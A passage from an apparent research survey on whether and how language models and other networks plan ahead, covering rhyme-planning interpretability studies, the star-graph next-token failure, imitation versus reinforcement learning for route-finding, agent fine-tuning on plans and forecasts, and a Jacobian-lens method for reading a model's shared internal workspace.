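Ruoss and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, tested how much of a planner's skill a network can learn from recorded evaluations. They used Stockfish, a chess program that searches, to estimate the value of every legal move in 530 million positions from 10 million Lichess games. Stockfish would have needed 24 years to produce these 15 billion values one at a time. The researchers then trained transformers with up to 270 million weights to predict the values. Without any search, the largest networks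 reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people, which is grandmaster level.

The networks' predictions never influenced their training data, so a network can learn to play very well without acting. But the data were unusually informative, because Stockfish's values cover bad moves as well as good ones. Records of games mostly contain the moves that players thought were good, and Ostrovski and colleagues' passive Atari networks failed largely because they never learned how bad the other moves were. According to *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026), the 2895 rating came from learning Stockfish's values, although the team also tested networks that predicted moves directly.

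Like AlphaGo's win rates, the rating doesn't show whether the network looks ahead. A player can choose a move by estimating the value of each legal move and picking the highest, which compares alternatives only one move deep.

### Rhymes in Claude 3.5 Haiku

The best-known evidence of planning in a language model comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025). The researchers studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. They trained a second network to reproduce Haiku's internal activity using 30 million features, many of which respond to a single recognizable concept. This let them trace which features contributed to a given word and edit those features in Haiku itself.

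Given the line about the man who saw a carrot and had to grab it, Haiku wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for both "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before Haiku began the second line. The "rabbit" features also activated features for comparisons, which promoted the word "like". When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", Haiku tended to end with "habit" and changed the middle of the line to fit. These edits worked only at the line break. In a random sample of 25 poems, the researchers injected features for "rabbit" or "green", and Haiku ended its line with the injected word 70% of the time. With "green" injected after a first line about the moon's gentle light, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green."

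Haiku therefore meets both of Hanna and Ameisen's conditions for planning, at least in these poems. It also holds two candidate endings at once, which is closer to Bush and colleagues' definition than settling on the first rhyme it finds would be. But the experiments don't show that it compares the lines the two words would lead to. "Rabbit" may have had the stronger features from the start.

Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated. Haiku may have improvised the rest, or their method may have missed the features. A more serious problem with using Haiku as evidence about prediction is that Anthropic had already post-trained it as an assistant, so the planning could have come from pretraining or post-training.

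### Rhymes in base models

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, looked for the same behaviour in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, including base models. For each pair of rhymes, they averaged a model's activity over lines ending in each rhyme and took the difference. Adding this difference to the model's activity at the end of a new first line should switch the model from one rhyme to the other. Gemma 2 9B originally continued one couplet with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". After the edit towards "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

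The edits changed the rhyme about as often as the models rhymed without them, except in two of the weakest base models. However, a change of rhyme is poor evidence of planning here. In most of the models, the edit worked only when applied at the last word of the first line. Changing how the model represents that word is much like changing the word itself, so even a model that looked for a rhyme only when it reached the end of the second line would change its rhyme.

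In a second, more informative test, the team removed the couplet's first line and the last word of its second line, then asked the model to complete what was left. If the model had chosen the remaining words to lead to its rhyme, those words should still make that rhyme more likely, even with no sign that the text came from a couplet. Every model produced words with the original rhyme more often than chance. The effect was generally stronger in larger models and after instruction tuning, a form of post-training on examples of following instructions. Base models therefore shape their lines to fit the rhyme to some extent.

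Hanna and Ameisen found weaker evidence of planning in Qwen-3 models with up to 14 billion parameters. Editing rhyme features made the larger models use a new rhyme about 40% of the time. The edits also changed the words before the rhyme, but the new words made the new rhyme no easier to reach than the old ones had. The researchers concluded that these models identify a rhyme early but rarely write the line to lead up to it.

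These results are compatible if most of the preparation happens in the last few words. A model could pass the completion test by writing most of a line without a planned ending, then setting up "in the night" just before it needs "night". Maar and colleagues found that the parts of Gemma 2 9B that carry the rhyme forward mostly affect its output near the end of the line. Hanna and Ameisen also found a few features in the larger Qwen models that seemed to plan short phrases. Activating these features in ordinary stories sometimes produced a suitable phrase, such as "had a recurring dream". But even in the 14-billion-parameter model, only about 10% of the outputs contained the target word, made sense and had adapted to it.

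### What changes with scale

On simpler tasks, planning develops as models grow. Hanna and Ameisen gave Qwen-3 models sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the next word should be "an" because "accountant" follows. The two smallest models always chose "a". Performance improved with size, but only the model with 14 billion parameters chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that required it.

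In a similar task about counting animals, the smaller models could work out that one dog was left but still wrote "there are 1 dog", so they didn't fail for lack of knowledge. The models with 4 and 8 billion parameters had features for the coming word, and amplifying those features made "an" much more likely. Far fewer of these features were active when the models failed than when they succeeded.

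Base models did slightly better than their instruction-tuned versions on "a" and "an", but worse on "is" and "are". Hanna and Ameisen attribute this to the training data, because the "is" and "are" task involves arithmetic, a focus of instruction tuning. If they are right, post-training improved planning where it provided relevant practice, but wasn't needed for planning to appear.

Larger models don't necessarily use a plan, though. In Ma and Rui's rhyming test, the rhyme became easier to decode at the line break as models grew, but only Gemma-3-27B used it there. They traced most of that model's transfer of the rhyme to five attention heads.

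### Preparation or by-product

A model may hold information about later words without having prepared it for them. In the word-guessing tasks, for example, representing "accountant" helps predict the next word. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?*, distinguish two explanations for such information. Under "pre-caching", the network computes something now because it will be useful later, even if it doesn't help with the next word. Under the "breadcrumbs" hypothesis, the network computes only what helps with the next word, and some of it happens to be useful later.

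Ordinary training can reward pre-caching because later positions in a transformer can read what earlier positions computed. If $\ell_t$ is the loss at position *t*, and we treat the weights used at each position *s* as a separate copy $\theta_s$, the gradient is

$$\nabla L=\sum_t\sum_{s\le t}\frac{\partial \ell_t}{\partial \theta_s}.$$

The terms with $s<t$ reward earlier computation for its effect on later predictions. Training a "myopic" transformer omits those terms, so it learns to compute at each position only what helps predict the next word. The difference in performance between an ordinary transformer and a myopic one measures how much deliberate preparation helps.

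A transformer learned to pre-cache on an artificial dataset. On natural language, breadcrumbs explained the results better, especially in smaller models, although pre-caching mattered more in larger ones. This fits the rhyming results reasonably well. The "rabbit" features at Haiku's line break look like pre-caching, since the next word, "His", would have suited either ending.

### Code before and after instruction tuning

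In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-2B on short programming problems. They counted a feature as planning if it promoted a word the model would write later, and if suppressing the feature early removed that word and changed the words leading up to it. For example, to sort pairs by their second element, the instruction-tuned model had to write a comma and then an instruction containing the number 1. A feature for "1" was active before the comma, and when the researchers suppressed it, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, and its program failed.

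The method gave a clear answer for 24 of the first 60 problems that the instruction-tuned model solved. That model planned on 13 of them and improvised on 11. The base model solved all 11 problems on which the instruction-tuned model improvised, but only 7 of the 13 on which it planned.

The base model often failed because it didn't choose the right plan. On a problem about tetrahedral numbers (the number of balls in a triangular pyramid), both versions had features for the "2" in the correct formula, but the base model also had features for a minus sign that led to a wrong one. Suppressing the minus sign features made it write the correct formula. The researchers conclude that instruction tuning refines planning that already exists.

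I find that conclusion plausible, but these results give it only limited support. The sample is small, and the instruction-tuned model's perfect score follows from how the team chose the problems. The criteria may also be too loose. In the tetrahedral problem, the earliest feature that met them was in the first layer, at the word "find" in the instructions. A transformer processes each word using only that word and those before it, so at that point the model apparently had no information about what it was supposed to find. The feature affected the formula, but it is very unlikely to have been a plan for it.

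### Copying valid plans

The tasks so far involve a single later word. In *A Close Look At World Model Recovery in Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners*, Emami, Qiang and Graf (2026) trained a model to produce whole plans by predicting recorded ones. The model was the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 9B, so it had not been trained only to predict, but the new training was passive. In one task, Blocksworld, a robot arm rearranges blocks into a required stack. The arm can hold only one block at a time and can't pick up a block that has another on top.

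Three versions of the model each learned to copy a different kind of plan. The first copied plans from a standard planning program. The second copied random walks, in which the arm made random valid moves and the team recorded the final arrangement of blocks as the goal. The third copied random walks that never returned to an earlier arrangement. All three solved nearly every new problem with three to five blocks, the range they had trained on.

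The researchers then probed the model's activity for a world model. The probes could identify almost perfectly whether a possible next action was valid, although training had included only valid ones. They could also detect whether the arm was empty, but were much worse at detecting how the blocks were stacked, which is central to the task. The model had therefore learned the rules at least partly, but its representation of the state seemed either incomplete or in a form that simple probes can't decode.

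The team also checked whether the model gave every valid next action a higher probability than every invalid one, and tested the model on problems with more blocks.

| Plans the model copied | Valid actions all ranked above invalid ones | Goals reached with 6 blocks | Goals reached with 10 blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random walks | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| Random walks without repeated arrangements | 36% | 53% | 0% |
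| Plans from the planning program | 9% | 59% | 6% |

The version that ranked valid actions best did worst on larger problems. With ten blocks, 58% of its plans still contained only valid actions, but none reached the goal. It had kept much of its information about the rules but couldn't use it to solve these problems, which illustrates why a world model isn't a planner. Probes showed that the version that copied the planning program could still tell valid actions from invalid ones, despite its low ranking score. It had learned to predict good moves, so its training didn't reward giving a high probability to valid but pointless ones.

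Emami and colleagues did not test whether the models used the information the probes decoded. The steep decline with extra blocks suggests that, through imitation, the models learned something narrower than a general procedure for solving Blocksworld.

### A graph that next-word training fails to solve

*The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) gives the strongest evidence that training a network to predict can fail to produce planning, even when the recordings contain perfect plans. The task uses a star-shaped graph, with several separate arms leading out from a central node. The network receives the central node, a goal node at the end of one arm, and a shuffled list of the graph's connections, and must write out the path from the centre to the goal.

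Suppose there are five arms of four nodes each. The centre is node 7, the goal is node 88, and the correct path is 7 → 12 → 40 → 3 → 88. Only the first step is difficult, because five nodes follow 7. An easy way to choose the right one is to work backwards from the goal. Only node 3 leads to 88, only 40 leads to 3, and only 12 leads to 40, so the path must start with 12.

During ordinary training, however, the network is given the correct earlier nodes when it predicts each later one. Given 12, it can find 40 by looking up the connection that starts at 12, and it can find 3 and 88 the same way. This shortcut predicts three of the four nodes perfectly without looking ahead. It doesn't help with the first node, so on a new graph the network picks an arm at random and is right one time in five.

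Log loss is lower for a network that looks ahead. Guessing among five arms gives a loss of $-\ln\frac15\approx1.61$ on every new graph, while a network that worked backwards would have a loss near zero. But gradient descent has little to guide it towards that solution, because the network must chain three look-ups correctly to get the first node right. If there were ten candidate operations for each look-up, there would be 1,000 combinations, and a combination with one wrong step would do no better than guessing. Learning to predict the later nodes could have taught the network these steps one at a time, but the shortcut has already made those nodes easy to predict.

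The results match this account closely. The researchers trained a small transformer, GPT-2 Large (a larger transformer already trained on ordinary text), and Mamba (a network with a different design). All three fitted their 200,000 training graphs perfectly, presumably by memorizing the first nodes, but were right about 20% of the time on new five-arm graphs. When the researchers supplied a random first node, the networks followed that node's arm to its end almost every time, whether or not it led to the goal.

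Two changes to the training objective fixed the failure, and neither involved acting. The table shows the share of correct paths on new five-arm graphs.

| What the network learned to predict | Small transformer | GPT-2 Large | Mamba |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each node, given the correct earlier ones | 19.1% | 19.4% | 20.2% |
| Every node, without seeing the earlier ones | 0% | 99.0% | 0% |
| Each node of the path in reverse | 100% | 99.6% | 99.1% |

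Reversing the path makes the task easy because each step then has only one possible answer, so the network doesn't need to look ahead. Hiding the earlier nodes forces the network to work out the path from the graph alone. During training, GPT-2 Large learned the nodes nearest the goal first, then those closer to the centre. By the end, it must have been computing the whole route before producing the first node. It did this by following the only route back from the goal, so although it looked ahead, it may never have compared alternatives.

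This second repair worked only for GPT-2 Large on the five-arm graph, and it failed even for that model when the graph had two arms of about 20 nodes. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) also notes that the method did not work consistently.

Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect that similar failures occur in story writing, where an author must plan a twist before writing the events that lead up to it, but they did not test this. They acknowledge that they also did not test very large models, and that a model might solve the task if earlier training taught it to find paths step by step. They doubt that reinforcement learning from preferences would help a model that gives the right plan almost no probability.

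The star graph is unusual because looking only part of the way ahead doesn't improve predictions. In chess, looking one move further ahead solves some positions, and looking two moves further solves more, so a network can improve gradually. Bachmann and Nagarajan point out that networks can learn the star graph when its arms are very short. Natural text probably contains both short and long dependencies, which might let a model learn to plan in stages. Training on prediction therefore seems most likely to produce planning when a little planning already improves the score and the preceding text doesn't reveal the answer.

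### How far ahead and how widely predictors plan

In most language tasks, the plans that researchers have confirmed with edits are short. When a model chooses "an" to fit "accountant", the planned word comes immediately after. In Ma and Rui's couplets, the rhyme comes about eight tokens after the line break, and only some models use a plan formed at the break. On ordinary text, their probes predicted the word eight tokens ahead no better than a guess based on word frequencies. This is weak evidence that models don't routinely represent what they will write that far in advance.

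The evidence for planning further ahead is weaker. Hanna and Ameisen asked models to continue a story with a sentence that introduced an animal. In some models, a probe could often predict the animal from the model's activity at the end of the prompt. But when they replaced that activity with activity from a prompt that had led to a different animal, the model switched to that animal less than 10% of the time, so the information the probe found did little to determine the choice.

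The range also depends on the task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) measured how much information a network's activity contains about later tokens. This information declined steadily with distance on artificial grammars but stayed comparatively high on path-finding problems, whether the network had learned to predict one token at a time or several. Looking further ahead is also useful in chess, where Leela's range was up to seven moves.

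There is much less evidence that one planner serves many tasks. In Gemma 2 9B, Maar and colleagues found two attention heads that carried most of the effect of a rhyme edit in the four couplets they analysed. The model also chose "a" or "an" to suit a coming answer when it answered questions, but those two heads contributed little there, and a different head seemed to matter. Hanna and Ameisen found different mechanisms for articles and couplets, and think models acquire planning piecemeal, starting with the cases that reduce the loss most. Nainani and colleagues saw Gemma-2-2B alternate between planning and improvising within a single program.

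The planning in these networks looks more like the work of several local planners than of one central planner, although the tasks are simple and most of the models are small. Nobody in these studies damaged the parts of a network used for one kind of planning and checked whether unrelated kinds got worse.

Researchers therefore can't treat predictors as a control group that lacks planning. If an agent built from a language model plans, some of that planning may predate its training as an agent. To attribute an effect to that training, researchers would have to show that the agent plans further ahead than the base model, or that tasks which relied on separate mechanisms in the base model now use the same one.

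## What reward training and agentic fine-tuning add to a language model's planning

A language model that plans when acting as an agent may have learned to plan in pretraining, by imitating recorded runs, or from reward. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) compares imitation with reward training on a task simple enough to analyse mathematically.

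### Learning routes by imitation and by reward

Wang and colleagues trained a small transformer to find routes through a graph of 100 nodes joined by one-way links. The transformer reads a start and a goal, then writes the route one node at a time. It first learned by imitating ten random routes for each of roughly 20% of the start-goal pairs that a route connects. They then continued training on the same pairs, either with more imitation of the same routes or with RL on routes the transformer generated itself, and tested it on the remaining pairs.

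A graph of six nodes is enough to show the difference. Suppose A links to B and C, B links to D, C links to D and F, and D links to E. F is a dead end. The recordings contain three routes:

- to E: A → B → D → E
- to D: A → C → D
- to F: A → C → F

Now we ask for a route from C to E. The recordings include both of the links it needs, but no recorded route to E passes through C. Wang and colleagues assume that the transformer's choice depends only on the current node *j* and the goal *g*, which its attention patterns roughly confirmed. They prove that the best imitator then copies frequencies:

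$$P(k \mid g, j) = \frac{N_{g,j,k}}{\sum_{k'} N_{g,j,k'}},$$

where $N_{g,j,k}$ is the number of times a recorded route to *g* goes from *j* to *k*. At C with goal E, every count is zero. The imitator's loss is the same whatever it does there, so it might well go to F. It has learned which nodes occur together on the way to each goal, and nothing in its training rewards it for working out that C leads to E because C leads to D and D leads to E. (The star-graph networks failed for a different reason, a shortcut that their training supplied.)

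In RL, the transformer received a reward of 1 for a valid route and 0 otherwise. With that reward, the policy gradient loss is the same as the loss for imitating the correct routes that the transformer has just generated. Any advantage must therefore come from the new routes. When our transformer practises going from A to E, it will occasionally try C, as long as imitation hasn't reduced the probability of that step to zero. If it continues to D and E, it learns from the reward to choose D when it is at C and heading for E. It can then solve the test question without having trained on it.

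In the experiment, further imitation steadily reduced accuracy on the test pairs, while policy-gradient training improved it. Acting helped by producing better data. A passive copy with the same weights would get the same updates if it imitated the same successful routes in the same order.

### Why policy gradients lose routes and Q-learning keeps them

Suppose a transformer chooses equally often between two equally good routes, A → B → D → E and A → C → D → E, but six of its next ten successful routes happen to go through B. With a learning rate of 0.1, the probability of B rises to 55%. Both routes earn the same reward, so training doesn't correct the shift. These chance shifts accumulate, and a route that has become rare has few chances to recover. Wang and colleagues prove that, on average, the probabilities never move closer to an even split. After their transformer reached 100% accuracy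 on the training pairs, it continued to lose alternative routes until all 100 attempts at each pair produced the same one. Its accuracy on the test pairs eventually fell as well.

Developers often counter this with a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The probability *q* of each step that remains in use then settles at

$$q(k) \propto q_{\text{base}}(k)\, e^{p(k)/\lambda},$$

where *p* is the chance that the step belongs to a valid route and λ is the strength of the penalty. The penalty preserves alternatives, but it also preserves mistakes. If the starting model goes from C to the dead end 90% of the time, it will still do so 55% of the time with λ = 0.5. With λ = 0.1, it will almost always choose correctly.

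Q-learning avoids the problem by estimating the value of each step, which is its immediate reward plus the value of the best step that could follow. Wang and colleagues gave a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for using a link that doesn't exist. For goal E, the step from D to E is worth 1, so the steps to D from B and C are also worth 1, and so are the steps from A to B and from A to C. The step from C to F is worth 0. These values don't depend on how often the transformer takes each route, so training preserves both good routes. Q-learning also did significantly better than the policy gradient on the test pairs.

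The comparison isn't quite fair, because Q-learning received feedback on every link, while the policy gradient received feedback only on whether the whole route was valid. When Q-learning had only the whole-route reward, its accuracy fell to nearly zero. Without a penalty for impossible jumps, the values of different steps became the same.

Q-learning worked about as well when it learned from routes that the starting model had generated. The learner's own choices didn't influence that training data. It needed evidence about which steps work, but didn't have to collect that evidence by acting.

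It is also doubtful that any of these transformers plan. Wang and colleagues analysed a simplified version in which Q-learning gives each possible next node one point if a link leads to it and one point if the goal can be reached from it, then subtracts one. The transformer can look up both facts without forming a sequence of actions, so it doesn't plan in Bush and colleagues' sense. Most of the route-finding happened during training.

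### Whether RL adds abilities

The policy gradient can only reward routes that a model already generates occasionally. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) investigated whether this also limits larger language models, using pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts.

Suppose a base model solves each of 100 problems on 2% of attempts. After RL, it solves each of 50 problems on 90% of attempts and never solves the other 50. With one attempt per problem, RL raises the expected score from 2 to 45. With 256 attempts per problem, the base model solves about 99 problems and the RL-trained model solves only 50.

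Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, with less extreme numbers. RL-trained models did better with one attempt, but their base models overtook them with tens or hundreds. On one benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this, because when the researchers read the base model's solutions to the 25 hardest questions it had solved on another benchmark, they found at least one valid chain of reasoning for 24 of them. They conclude that RL makes existing solutions more frequent but reduces the range of problems a model can solve. The loss of diversity in the graph experiment could be one cause of this narrower range.

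*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (Du, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result from a smaller test. The test used 29 problems that the base model got wrong and the RL-trained model got right when both always chose the most probable next token. With random sampling, the base model solved each one within 64 attempts.

The replies focus on tasks where base models do much worse. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reports that a model with 4 billion parameters solved none of a family of puzzles in 128 attempts, but solved all of them after several stages of RL. The original model may still have had some chance of success, though one too small to be useful in practice. If it made 128 attempts at each of the 100 test puzzles, a success rate of about 0.02% would be consistent with no successes.

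Other replies suggest that RL can combine existing skills in new ways. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) trained a model on puzzles that involve making a target number from given numbers, but excluded every puzzle with a solution of the form A/B + C or a longer form built on it. The model still learned to use those forms. Its base version could write them but very rarely did so for the right puzzles, even with 512 times as many attempts, seemingly because it couldn't tell when they were useful.

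In *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026), a model trained by imitation to apply three operations in a row solved only 4.8% of new problems that needed four. RL on single operations raised this to 14.8%, and RL on three-operation problems raised it to 42.6%, so practice at combining operations helped more than practice at each one. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) found that RL built new combinations only when the model already had the component skills. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) also concludes that the outcome of RL depends on the base model's skills and the RL data.

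These results are easier to reconcile for planning than participants in the debate suggest, because a new plan usually consists of familiar steps in a new order. Reliability also matters more in long tasks, because errors compound. A model that gets each of 20 steps right 80% of the time completes the task on about 1% of attempts. At 99% per step, it succeeds 82% of the time. Given 256 attempts, even the less reliable model would probably succeed at least once, so both would count as able to do the task under pass@256. But an agent that can't undo its actions may get only one attempt.

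Yue and colleagues mostly tested single answers to questions in mathematics, programming and image reasoning. They suggest that training over many rounds of interaction with an environment might enable a model to do things its base model can't, so their results don't settle what agentic RL adds.

### How few weights RL changes

*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared the weights of ten models before and after RL. RL left between 68.5% and 96% of each model's weights unchanged, ignoring differences too small to count at the precision used. Supervised fine-tuning left only 6–15% unchanged. Even DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which was trained with more than 8,000 steps of RL directly from a base model, kept 86% of its weights unchanged.

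Mukherjee and colleagues attribute the sparsity of RL's weight changes mainly to training on text close to what the model already produces. Supervised fine-tuning on a model's own successful answers also changed few weights. The size of the change therefore partly reflects where the data came from, so sparse changes don't by themselves show that RL merely adjusts existing abilities.

Even a small share of a large model's weights can be a large number. Among the models with 70 billion parameters, the one with the fewest changes still had 4.8% of its weights change, which is over 3 billion. That is about thirty times the number of weights in the whole Leela network, which can look several moves ahead in chess. The changes were spread across nearly all the layers and were close to full rank, so they couldn't be reduced to adjustments in a few directions. Weight counts can't show whether RL built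 a planner, made an existing one more reliable, or only changed how answers look.

### Training an agent on plans

Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan (2026), in *DCAS*, tried to teach planning by imitation. They ran Qwen3-Coder-30B, a programming model, in the Claude Code scaffold on 500 real software problems. It solved 42.8% without a planning turn and 48.2% when it first wrote its own plan. With plans from Claude Sonnet 4.5, a stronger model, it solved 57.8%. Written plans can help, although the planning phase also gave the model extra time to explore the code.

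The team then collected 576 successful runs from another model, GLM-4.7, each with a planning phase and then an execution phase. They fine-tuned one copy of Qwen3-Coder-30B on the planning phases alone and another on both phases.

| Fine-tuning | No planning turn | With its own planning turn |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.8% | 48.2% |
| Plans only | 53.8% | 53.2% |
| Plans and execution | 52.8% | 55.8% |

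Thangarajah and colleagues distinguish explicit planning, where the model writes a plan before it starts, from implicit planning, which includes how it divides up the work, when it stops exploring and how it recovers from failure. Training on plans improved the model even without a planning turn, so they argue that it taught implicit planning. Adding training on execution then taught the model to use an explicit plan.

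The roughly ten-point gains are convincing, but the evidence for two separate kinds of planning is weak. With 500 problems, each score has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so the 3-point benefit of a planning turn after full training could be partly due to chance. The untrained model gained more from a planning turn, 5.4 points. No copy of the model was trained on execution alone, so the improvement may have come from training on successful work in the same scaffold, since even the planning phases involved exploring code with the scaffold's tools.

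The gains were much smaller in other scaffolds. The fully trained model with a planning turn beat the original model without one by 13 points in Claude Code, 7 points in a minimal scaffold and 3.4 points in OpenCode. Another fine-tuned model scored 49.7% in the scaffold that produced its training runs and 20.4% in the minimal one. Before fine-tuning, the same model dropped less, from 25.2% to 14.0%. A general planner should transfer better, although incompatible tool formats and other differences between scaffolds may explain some of the losses.

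All the fine-tuning in these experiments was imitation learning, and the team measured only how many problems the models solved. They didn't score the fine-tuned models' plans or examine their activations.

### Training an agent to predict consequences

In *Internalizing the Future*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a 2-billion-parameter model to write a forecast before each action. The forecast describes what is likely to happen next and gives a probability that the current plan will succeed.

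Fine-tuning on examples of forecasts wasn't enough to improve the model's average score on tasks that required searching for facts. The model used the required format 99.86% of the time, but its score fell from 38.2 to 37.4. Zhang and colleagues call this a "format-capability gap". In one example, the model predicted that a search would provide the answer and gave its plan 100% confidence, but didn't specify what it needed to find.

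They addressed it with three stages of training:

1. The model trained on a large set of recorded agent runs, with descriptions of later events inserted before some of the actions. It had to predict each description from what came before it.
2. Fine-tuning taught it to write its forecasts in a fixed format.
3. RL rewarded correct answers, forecasts whose keywords turned up later in the run, and accurate estimates of success.

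If *q* is the stated probability of success and *I* is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, the reward for the estimate is

$$I-(q-I)^2.$$

An estimate of 90% earns 0.99 if the answer is correct and −0.81 if it is wrong. Whatever its chance of being correct, the model earns the most on average by stating that chance. The following table shows average scores on seven sets of search questions after RL.

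| Recorded runs used in the first stage | Fine-tuning | RL | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Without forecasts | Ordinary | 46.1 |
| Ordinary | With forecasts | Ordinary | 47.0 |
| With later events inserted | Without forecasts | Ordinary | 45.2 |
| With later events inserted | With forecasts | Ordinary | 49.1 |
| With later events inserted | With forecasts | Also rewards accurate forecasts | 50.6 |

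The early training helped only when the model also learned to write forecasts. Removing the success estimates and using ordinary RL gave 48.7, while removing only the keyword reward from the full method gave 50.1. In mathematics, the full method raised average accuracy from 28.0% to 29.5% and the share of problems solved within 30 attempts from 52.2% to 60.0%.

The first stage, passive prediction, and the forecasting format together account for 3.0 of the 4.5 points gained on search. Rewarding accurate forecasts adds the other 1.5. When the team skipped fine-tuning and used RL alone, the reward for correct answers selected for guessing, and the model stopped using the search tool and scored about 23.

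Other researchers have used RL to train the predictions themselves. *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) rewards a model for predicting the next state before training it on task success, and reports improvements on two benchmarks of long tasks. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) trained a model to predict how an environment would respond and then examined its written reasoning on command-line tasks. Where the reasoning contained a prediction, accuracy rose from 69.9% to 78.3%. In one task, a mail server was rejecting a recipient. Before this training, the model wrongly predicted that changing the server's routing would help. Afterwards, it correctly predicted that the server would reject the address before checking the routing, and it fixed the list of recipients instead.

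### Written plans and internal plans

Zhang and colleagues measured answers and written forecasts, and *Qwen-AgentWorld* checked written predictions. Neither study established what the models computed but didn't write down. A written plan can be part of a model's planning, because the model reads it before it acts. But a model can also write a plan that doesn't affect what it does, or select an action internally before it writes anything.

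*Train An Imaginative Agent* (2026) reports the clearest change in written planning, in a model that solves Sokoban puzzles by reasoning in words and predicting what the board will look like. Before RL, only 32% of the model's second plans followed a first plan that had failed, compared with 100% after RL. The model had learned to predict the result of a plan, judge it, and look for another only if it failed. When it did consider alternatives, it also explored slightly more of them, an average of 1.95 instead of 1.70. Performance improved even on puzzles with four boxes, although RL had used only puzzles with three. This is good evidence that RL can organize written planning, but the study didn't use the probes that revealed plans inside the DRC.

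Du and colleagues looked inside one model before and after RL, but on mathematics problems. They used a single set of features to compare its activations at 13 points in training. The changes were small, and were largest in the late layers. The features that grew stronger mostly concerned arithmetic symbols, formatting and the start of new reasoning steps. Amplifying them in the model before RL raised the share of answers that were both correct and properly formatted from 5.0% to 19.2%, about the same as the 17.5% reached with RL. Accuracy regardless of format changed much less. Longer training raised it from 30.0% to 40.8%, so RL eventually improved more than formatting. The team didn't look for plans, and the features they tracked came from activity at the end of the question, so they could have missed plans that form while the model writes.

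*Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature* (Shportko, Bhokare and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest comparison for agentic RL. It compares a 3-billion-parameter model before and after RL on tool use, using a crosscoder, a network that finds features in two models at once. A small set of features specific to the RL-trained version controlled its tool calls. Transferring their effect to the original model improved its tool calls by 6.8 percentage points, with an uncertainty of 5 points. These features help the model make a correct call, which it could do without planning how to use the result.

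*ParaScopes* (2025) provides some second-hand evidence of a broader change, citing a 2024 finding by Li and colleagues that RL from human feedback changes how models represent future text and makes their writing more structured. That training rewards answers people like, so the finding is weak evidence about agents that learn from the results of tool calls.

Written reasoning can also change which internal plans a probe finds. When Arghal and colleagues decoded GPT-OSS-20B's route through a grid, the model's activity after reasoning was better for predicting the next four moves, while its activity before reasoning was better for predicting five or more. The model may start with a rough route and then focus on its next few moves, or the later part of the route may become harder to decode. They studied only the finished model, so they couldn't tell which stage of training had produced the rough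 route.

Agentic RL may mainly change the plans that models write, and their unwritten plans may depend more on pretraining. Researchers could test this by applying the same probes and activation edits to one model before agentic training, after imitation training and after RL, having it act without written reasoning each time.

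## A shared workspace in language models, before and after post-training

A probe for one kind of plan, such as a rhyme or a route, can't show whether a model uses the same machinery for unrelated tasks. In July 2026, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic published a method that can read many kinds of content at once. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, they argue that Claude models have a small set of internal representations that many parts of the network share. They compare this set to the "global workspace" that some neuroscientists attribute to the brain.

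### Global workspace theory

Bernard Baars proposed global workspace theory in 1988 to explain why people are aware of only a little of what their brains do. On this theory, the brain has many specialized systems that work in parallel, such as ones for recognizing faces or keeping balance. A small amount of information at a time enters a shared workspace, which broadcasts it to all these systems. A driver can steer along a familiar road while thinking about dinner, but if a child runs into the road, the sight of the child becomes available to speech, memory and movement together. The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene, Lionel Naccache and Jean-Pierre Changeux later proposed that neurons with long connections form the workspace, and that information enters it suddenly, in an all-or-none step called ignition.

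A network could have a workspace whether or not the theory explains consciousness correctly. A workspace makes information available to any process that uses it, whereas the central switch that Redgrave and colleagues attribute to the basal ganglia selects between actions. A workspace could therefore carry a plan that a different system made.

### Reading what a model is disposed to say

A transformer keeps a vector of numbers for each token, and every layer reads this vector and adds to it. After the last layer, a fixed matrix $W_U$ turns the vector into a score for every possible next token. The Jacobian lens estimates how a small change to the vector in an earlier layer would affect the final vectors, both at the same token and at later ones. For layer ℓ, it computes the average

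$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\;t'\ge t,\;\text{text}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right],$$

where $h_{\ell,t}$ is the vector at layer ℓ for token *t*. The average covers all pairs of positions in 1,000 passages of text. In a single passage, a change might affect the output for reasons peculiar to that passage. Averaging leaves the words that a given pattern of activity generally disposes the model to say, now or later. To read an activation *h*, the researchers calculate

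$$\text{lens}(h) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h)\big),$$

which ranks every token in the model's vocabulary.

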